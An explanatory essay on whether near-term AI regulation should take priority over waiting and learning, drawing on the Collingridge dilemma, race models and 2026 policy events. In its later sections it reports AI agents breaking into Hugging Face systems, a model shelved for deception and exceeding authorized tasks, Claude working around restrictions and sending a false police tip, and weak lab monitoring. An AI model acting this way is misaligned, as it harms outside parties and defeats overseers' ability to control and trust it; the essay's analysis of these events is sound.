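# Whether near-term AI governance should take priority over patient long-run stewardship of AI development

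## What is the disagreement about?

AI governance is the mix of laws, public agencies, company policies and technical standards through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about when to regulate AI, though few think it should stay outside the law forever. For emerging technologies, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) wrote, "the true underlying question is not whether to regulate, but when." One camp wants binding law within the next few years, before AI systems and the companies behind them become too powerful or too embedded to control. The other wants to let the technology develop, watch what goes wrong, and hold back laws, money or political effort until people know where they will do the most good.

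Members of the US Congress face that choice in December 2026. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to capture frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists other proposals, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system. Democrats won both chambers in November, but it is unclear what shape their AI effort will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,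 Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A legislator who votes for such a bill has to set thresholds and duties for systems that may look quite different when the law takes effect. If the bill fails, the companies remain under existing state laws and a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. The fight over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, is also partly about time. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a federal proposal that would hold off state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

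### Two positions, and three kinds of patience

Near-term governance means binding rules, public oversight and enforcement capacity that governments put in place within the next few years. It includes measures as different as a duty to report accidents and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that Congress must act now because tech executives' incentives prevent them from reliably policing themselves.

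Patient stewardship means guiding AI over a long period by letting it develop, learning from what happens, and saving commitments or resources for later. People use such language for at least three largely unrelated attitudes.

One view is that AI development will correct itself because markets and courts catch faults in time. Dickinson (2026) gives this view a full legal defense in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then bad statutes, and that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good statutes would need. Dickinson concludes that "legal restrictions should follow innovation, not precede it." Until then, the general law of fraud, negligence, contract and consumer protection already applies to AI, and Dickinson would have courts adapt it case by case once someone has suffered an actual injury. Adam Thierer, a policy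 analyst, calls the same default "permissionless innovation." R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes it as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Trump's call for "self-policing" by the industry is a looser, political version of the same view.

A different approach is to hold legal authority in reserve. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while quickly building the capacity to act. Bullock (2026) distinguishes this from both permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle, under which the state would restrict frontier models until developers had adequately shown them to be safe. The attraction is option value, the gain from keeping a decision open until more is known. But a government must have a power before it can hold it in reserve,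 so it has to hire experts and obtain information beforehand, which is near-term governance under the definition above.

The last attitude comes from philanthropy and is not necessarily connected to legislation. Some longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, want to save money and effort for a later time when these might have more influence. The economist Philip Trammell has developed this idea for donors. A donor who invests now to give in 2050 could still support Congress legislating now.

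Mandatory incident reporting shows how the three positions differ. Dickinson would ask which existing legal principle covers the accident. Winter and Bullock have reason to like the measure if it is cheap for developers and informative for officials. The patient donor may have no objection but still not fund the campaign for it. An argument against one of these positions can therefore fail to apply to the other two.

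### The dilemma that both sides cite

Most writing on the subject goes back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. It describes a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow," as Genus and Stirling quote the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

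The car was one of Collingridge's cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has played out since, notes that people started cleaning up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. By the time a technology is that widespread, firms, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it as it is. Exhaust is also a standard example of an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who choose to impose it, since everyone on the street breathes the driver's fumes. The article finds that the benefits of innovation generally tend to be immediate and private, while the harms tend to be delayed and shared. That is a reason to doubt that the people building a technology will slow down unprompted.

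The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote that this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

Dickinson gives a good example of an obsolete rule in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government systems. In 1996 Congress extended the Act to essentially any machine connected to the internet. As computers became common at work, the Act's ban on "exceeding authorized access" could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. Lower courts split over that reading for decades, until the Supreme Court rejected it in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license-plate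 database for private reasons.

The story does not quite fit Dickinson's argument. Broad wording caused much of the damage, as did an amendment made ten years after the original law. The courts, whose adaptability Dickinson relies on, then took a quarter of a century to repair it.

Governance lag is the time from a triggering event or capability to a rule that is in force and enforced. One can measure it for any particular case, and a country might have a short lag for one kind of AI harm and a very long one for another.

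Advocates of early rules draw on Collingridge's warning about acting too late. They argue that if control gets harder every year, it should be exercised while it is still easy, and that if legislatures are slow, they should start sooner. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach has similarly argued for "upstream" governance, which begins before a technology is entrenched. Recent AI history gives them some support. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites scholars who observe that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

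Their opponents start from how little regulators know early on. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do not favor waiting, however, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Opponents also draw a different conclusion from the pacing problem. Dickinson reasons that if a rule will be out of date when it arrives, the law should not chase technology. Thierer, writing at the Technology Liberation Front (2018), notes that Larry Downes treats the law's slowness as closer to a benefit than a problem, but adds that few scholars of technology policy agree. Thierer himself complains that people who invoke the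 dilemma tend to assume the answer is to control a technology while it is young, and then rarely explain how.

The two sides describe the situation in mostly the same way, but they disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo. A harm, a market position or a rule is locked in when it has become very hard to reverse. Supporters of early action worry mainly about harms and about companies that grow too strong to regulate. Dickinson worries about rules that freeze early designs and protect incumbents. For example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social-media platforms to verify users' ages.

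Collingridge's own advice suits neither camp especially well. Genus and Stirling, who complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they read the rest of his work, say he preferred decisions that are easy to correct. He advised keeping several technical options open, favoring those with low fixed costs when no one knows how much harm an error would do, and continuing to scrutinize a technology after it has spread. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser likewise reject the idea that legislators have only one chance to regulate AI, but they concede that agreement on a rule is hard to reach and that institutions then prefer to leave the rule alone.

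The dilemma can sometimes be overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes many successes since the 1970s. Regulators could handle new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as through air pollutants from combustion. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers and agencies built precautions into the equipment and routines. The article finds that risks are harder to manage when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when the capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI looks much more like these harder cases. Acting late also works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI meets that condition.

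### Present harms and extinction risk

People often confuse this dispute with one over which dangers of AI deserve attention. Some critics want the focus on harm AI systems do today, such as biased hiring decisions, invasions of privacy and deepfakes. Others give priority to the possibility that future systems escape human control and cause human extinction, which writers in the field call existential risk.

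Whether someone is more concerned about present or future AI risks doesn't settle whether they want to act now or wait. Sanders wants an immediate law against a system that nobody has built yet. Dickinson is patient about deepfakes, which already exist, because fraud committed with them is already illegal. A longtermist donor might regard extinction as the most important risk and still keep the money invested for decades.

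Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, think the dispute over whether to focus on present harms or future catastrophe is mostly unnecessary, since the same measures often address both. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It can expose toxic output and show how easily someone could manipulate the model or extract dangerous information from it. They also expect a political benefit, because legislators can amend an existing law against present harms to cover new threats instead of starting from nothing, and fear of catastrophe can win over people who aren't moved by concerns about discrimination or privacy.

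Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates automated systems, accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. In Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*| they

 locate the trouble in a method of calculation. Multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a nearly endless line of future generations, and no injury to people alive now can compete with the result. Anyone who reasons that way, they argue, will always rank superintelligence above the systems already in use. They point to the money, too, including $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. And they suspect that companies find the subject convenient, because talk of a distant catastrophe costs them nothing this year.

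This reply applies only to people who put extinction above everything else. A legislator who merely thinks both dangers are real can still vote for a red-teaming rule. But others share AlgorithmWatch's worry about attention, and some raised it earlier. *Big bang, low bar* disputes an editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Researchers can test whether such talk crowds out other concerns.

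In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Treatment groups read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. In the last experiment, everyone answered all three questions.

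The doomsday headlines raised respondents' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, which respondents considered more likely than existential ones throughout the third study. The one possible exception was in the second study, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the effect disappeared in the larger third study.

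This is decent evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about bias or job losses. It shows little about whether these dangers compete for funding or legislative attention. Respondents can rate every danger highly, but a foundation's dollar or a committee's hearing day used for one danger can't be used for another. Seeing a few headlines on one occasion is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

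The political benefit that Tokson and colleagues hoped for is less certain. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. A year later, the public is more receptive to action. AP reports that a new group has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development altogether, and that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. The poll doesn't show whether that view comes from fear of extinction or from these more immediate concerns.

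## Does AI development correct its own faults if left to run?

People who want to hold off on new AI laws usually expect other pressures to correct faults in the meantime. Customers could drop a faulty product, or victims could sue. Developers could also find faults early by releasing systems gradually, and they could copy rivals that do better on safety. All of this depends on someone noticing the fault and having both a reason and the power to act.

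### Customers, courts and gradual release

A business that loses money on an AI system's mistakes will stop paying for the system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, predict in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that market forces will drive companies to keep their AI under control, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be worth using.

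Customers can push developers to fix errors only if they notice them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in tests it could partly rely on a diagnosis the physician had already made. Hospitals are expert buyers, yet they discovered these failures only by using the tool. Someone choosing a chatbot has much less information to judge it by. Customers also have little reason to stop using a product because it harms other people.

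Courts are supposed to cover that gap. As Dickinson argues, negligence and fraud law already applies to AI, so a stranger injured by a system can sue. But the stranger has to trace the injury to a defendant, which is easier for some products than others. Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with social media algorithms. When a driverless car hits someone, it is fairly clear which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done, so a court would have very little evidence linking an injury to a particular company.

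A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a more extreme version of this problem when they write that a company's eventual bankruptcy is "little consolation" if the company is so powerful that its carelessness could take down civilization.

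Gradual release has a better record. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Testing had missed the fault, and users found it while the stakes were low. Developers of driverless cars have spent more than two decades introducing the cars to slightly harder conditions, collecting data and improving them. Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will treat other AI systems much the same way. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important.

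Gradual release allows faults to be corrected in time if small faults come before large ones and resemble them. A system that behaved well only during tests, which researchers call deceptive alignment, would pass every early stage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. They may be right, but the protection would then come from the developer's skill at testing, since gradual release would reveal nothing until too late. Gradual release also doesn't prevent damage that a system causes while its developer is still testing it, as happened in 2026. Nor can a developer take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, after publishing them.

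### Copying the safer company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

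Unlike a lawsuit, copying between rivals can improve safety before anyone gets hurt. The evidence that this happens is mostly Amodei's own account, and Anthropic has an interest in the story. In a recent case that fits, Anthropic committed in the fall of 2026 to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has since agreed to allow at least some form of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #197*). However, the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, called for similar evaluators, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic or trying to please the president.

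Job candidates can reward only what they can see. A company gets credit for publishing safety research, but probably much less for quietly training its next model more slowly, even though slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice. Amodei also admits that while the leading company has the most influence over the others, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. But in the same essay he asks for legislation, so even the main advocate of the race to the top doesn't think it is enough.

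### AI as normal technology

Most of these corrections take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed argument that there will be time. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people will absorb it over decades, as they did electricity and the internet, and can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they consider electricity and the internet normal too.

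Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing better AI methods from building products with them and from getting people to use those products well. Invention can be fast while the other two are slow. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A major reason is safety, since it is hard to foresee what a complex model will do in every situation.

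AI adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old. Electricity, similarly, had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. Factory owners gained from it only after they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar reorganization, much of it separately in each industry, because a lot of what organizations know is not written down. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still predicted that the effects would take decades.

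Narayanan and Kapoor write that the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, since they think benefits and risks come primarily from deployment. That assumption is plausible for job losses, which depend on employers reorganizing work. It is much less plausible for harm from a criminal, who can use a new model on the day it comes out, or from a developer that loses control of its own experiments.

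They also don't expect companies to fix everything unprompted. They cite American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mine owners and early aviation companies, which all competed by neglecting safety until regulation forced them to bear the costs of the harm. Their more recent example is driverless cars, where safer companies have done better. Waymo, the most cautious, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its driverless unit and General Motors' Cruise was due to shut down in 2025. Yet by their own account, a big reason Cruise fell behind was that it lost its license, so safer companies did better partly because a regulator could take a careless one off the road.

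### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. There are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong.

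They therefore favor resilience, which means building up society's capacity to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licenses, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. In a phishing attack, for example, a thief might ask a model to write a persuasive email to a company's employee. The request doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or theft, so a developer who blocked such requests would also block honest users. Resilience measures such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect the employee no matter who or what wrote the message.

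They also think nonproliferation would fail. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep control. If everyone relied on a handful of approved models, one flaw would affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines worldwide in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some resilience measures would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they suggest pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Publishing powerful models openly, for example, gives defenders better tools and reduces the power of the largest companies, but it also gives everyone else the same models. Most of the essay's other proposals would help on either view of AI, including accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements for developers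 of high-stakes systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call some of these evidence-seeking policies, meaning rules meant mainly to make developers and governments produce and share information about risks. Many of the proposals are binding rules that a legislature could pass next year, so people who cite the essay as a reason to do nothing have misread it.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with them about jobs, since growth was still average and unemployment was under 5 percent, but not about safety. He argued that AI gains dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to keep some products off the market.

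Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organizations, so for misuse they argue instead about whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders had better access to their own systems and used these programs to fix the flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids may be in real danger this time.

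They also call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. By this standard, they regard voluntary testing of models before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest. They object to a licensing system that would have to expand as capable models got cheaper. They estimated that openly available models were only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain only months of delay.

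They raise the weak point of this reply themselves. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of these. Even the measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing, had led to no concrete federal action. A few months' delay also helps more if hospitals use it to fix their software than if they lack the money to do so.

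In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the "AI as normal technology" framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. By November, Anthropic was warning prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have published a response to the events of the autumn. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, lists no essays after August. They plan to publish a book in 2027, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

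### Costs to others and selective disclosure

Meatpackers and mine owners could neglect safety because workers and customers suffered most of the harm. An AI developer creates the same externality when its system harms outsiders. In a large enough accident, the developer's own staff and investors would suffer too, but their losses would be a tiny part of the total.

The developer also knows more about its system than anyone else and largely decides what to publish. Customers, plaintiffs, job candidates and rivals depend on that information. Admitting a fault can lose it sales and help people who sue, so a developer is tempted to publish the results that make it look careful and withhold the others. Outsiders could treat silence as a bad sign, but only if they knew there was something to report. The race to the top doesn't solve this, because a company can attract recruits by looking responsible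 even if it isn't.

### A small model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competition can make this worse in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. If that AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival.

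Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can accept defeat, with an expected value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or cut its own safety level to just under 0.4 and win the race, with an expected value of almost 0.4. It does better by cutting safety, so it does. The leader can remove this incentive only by lowering its own safety level to 0.4, where accepting defeat and overtaking are both worth 0.2 to the other team. The risk of disaster is then 60 percent. Both teams would be better off if the leader took every precaution and the other team let it win, but the leader can't trust the other team to do that.

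More generally, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead or less hostility between the teams therefore makes the race safer.

The model's most surprising result is that information increases the risk of disaster. If the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. When two such teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. When they know everyone's capability, the average risk is 67 percent, because the race is often close. With three teams, the risk is 67 percent without this information and averages 75 percent with it. If enmity is only 0.5, two uninformed teams take no risk, but two informed teams still run an average risk of about 42 percent.

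The model leaves out the sources of correction that an optimist would rely on. The teams race only once, so nobody can learn from a minor accident, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Every team wants to avoid disaster, but the model shows that this isn't enough to make them careful.

### A race with a shared danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Labs in the model have a fixed safety effort but choose how fast to move through a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab goes faster by putting more of its computing power into capability research. Greater capability and rapid jumps in capability both increase the danger, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from each.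 A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain.

Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk, for a lab to accept it. If one rule binds all the labs, they should accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent, which is the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A lab that decides alone, as one of three, counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the requirement triples to 0.75 percent. It would also lose ground in the contest for commercial leadership, which raises the requirement by another 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the requirement under a common rule. Labs deciding alone will therefore refuse a month of delay if the reduction in hazard falls between these two figures, even though the delay would be good for them as a group.

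| Case in Gan's main scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs decide separately, but speed doesn't help them win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

This gives an estimate of how much each incentive failure matters, which the 2016 model can't provide. Removing the contest eliminates most of the extra risk, even though each lab still ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. But the estimate depends on which failure Gan removes first. If Gan starts by making each lab count all the danger from its own research and leaves the contest in place, the risk falls to 33 percent. The two failures multiply each other, and Gan finds that neither alone explains a race this fast.

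Voluntary restraint also achieves little in the model. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. Extra safety work also helps less than one would expect. When every lab has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk falls to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. Amodei's account of hiring can still be true, since a practice such as letting in evaluators reduces a company's speed much less than slowing its research program would.

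Openness has a different effect here than in the earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where seeing rivals' progress makes close races more dangerous. Gan considers a case in which labs immediately publish their discoveries about capabilities, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real labs would delay publication or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

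None of these numbers is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs were racing, not whether they are. When Gan lowers the risk to 25 percent, the contest explains slightly less than half of the extra danger on average. Below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for AI risk in general, but Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

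The common rule in the table would nearly stop capability research, and the model leaves out what customers and patients would lose as a result. It also assumes that safety researchers learn a lot from extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident partly supports both accounts. Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that researchers described the intrusion as noisy and stoppable, so better ordinary defenses might have been enough, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports smaller warning signs two months earlier, and such signs make gradual correction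 possible. But OpenAI didn't act on them quickly enough, as it has since acknowledged about some of them, and another company bore the consequences.

By early November the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general were investigating, which supports Dickinson's point that authorities don't need an AI statute to pursue a case. It is too early to say whether the investigations will change OpenAI's incentives. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents will distract investigators from management's decisions and help the company defend itself. If they are right, tracing harm to a responsible party could be hard even when everyone knows whose system caused it.

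OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures (Mowshowitz, *AI #188*) is the best example of self-correction. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI found these faults before customers did and gave up a major product launch, which a simple model of companies racing each other would not predict. But the company was under unusual scrutiny after the July break-in, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would have done in a quieter year. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

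Anthropic's report of October 9 can be read as evidence for or against self-correction. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it published the cases and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as a believer in self-correction would hope. However, in one of the cases, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, and Anthropic, despite its strong reputation for safety, took two months to detect and report it. The police had marked the tip as spam, so little harm came of it, but they called the delay "unacceptable," according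 to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The clearest evidence on disclosure is an October 20 review by the evaluation group METR of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders see the examples, but a customer or legislator who read only the published report would have gotten too favorable an impression.

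METR's best guess was still that the risk was low. It reached that view mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. For now, the low risk depends largely on the models' limited capabilities, which Anthropic and its competitors are all working to increase.

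## When is waiting worth more than acting?

If METR is right that the risk was low in mid-2026, a legislature might consider waiting a year or two before passing a binding rule. By then it would know more about what the models can do and which safeguards work, but any harm the rule could have prevented in the meantime would already have happened. Economists have studied choices like this for half a century, and their work gives a fairly precise account of when waiting is better than acting.

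### The option to regulate later

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) argues that legislatures should not hurry to regulate AI just because AI companies move faster than they do, as most people who notice the gap conclude. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. When the price of oil is uncertain, a company with a drilling license can wait and drill only if the price rises, so the license has value even while unused. Rinehart thinks regulators hold a similar option, because they can keep their authority in reserve until they know more, and they lose some of that flexibility by acting now. On this view, a new AI law would have to do enough good to outweigh both its ordinary costs and the option value it destroys.

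The theory predates its use in AI policy. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A planner who leaves the land alone can develop it later, but nobody can restore it once it has been developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should therefore hold back somewhat more than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* applied the same logic to companies. A company that can't recover the money it spends on a factory should build only when the expected profit is well above the cost.

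In both cases, waiting has extra value because one choice is harder to undo than the other. Arrow and Fisher wanted to delay land development. Applied directly to AI, their argument would support delaying the technology wherever its spread is hard to reverse, but Rinehart uses the same reasoning to support delaying laws. That works only if a bad law is harder to get rid of than a bad technology. Rinehart doesn't argue for this, although the courts took decades to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which shows that a bad law can be hard to undo.

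Like Dickinson, Rinehart argues that existing law limits the harm of waiting. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents are already relevant to AI. He accepts that uncertainty about future rules is costly for companies, and he thinks Meta supports a federal law on children's apps mainly because complying with one law is easier than dealing with many state laws and lawsuits. But he thinks badly drafted state laws could cost even more than the uncertainty.

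The owner of a financial option can exercise it immediately, but legislators first need a bill, a majority to pass it and an agency able to enforce it.

### A two-period example

An invented example shows how much these details matter. Suppose a new technology has a 0.3 probability of being harmful. If it is, it does 50 units of damage in each of two periods. A rule would prevent all of this damage, but it costs 10 units per period even if the technology is harmless. At the end of period one, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful.

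| Course of action | Period one | Period two | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, and repeal the rule if the technology is harmless | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 13 |
| Wait, and adopt the rule if the technology is harmful | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 18 |
| Act now, with no possibility of repeal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Act now with a rule that stops only half the damage, then correct or repeal it | 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 17.5 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 20.5 |
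| Wait, but the rule arrives a period late | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 30 |

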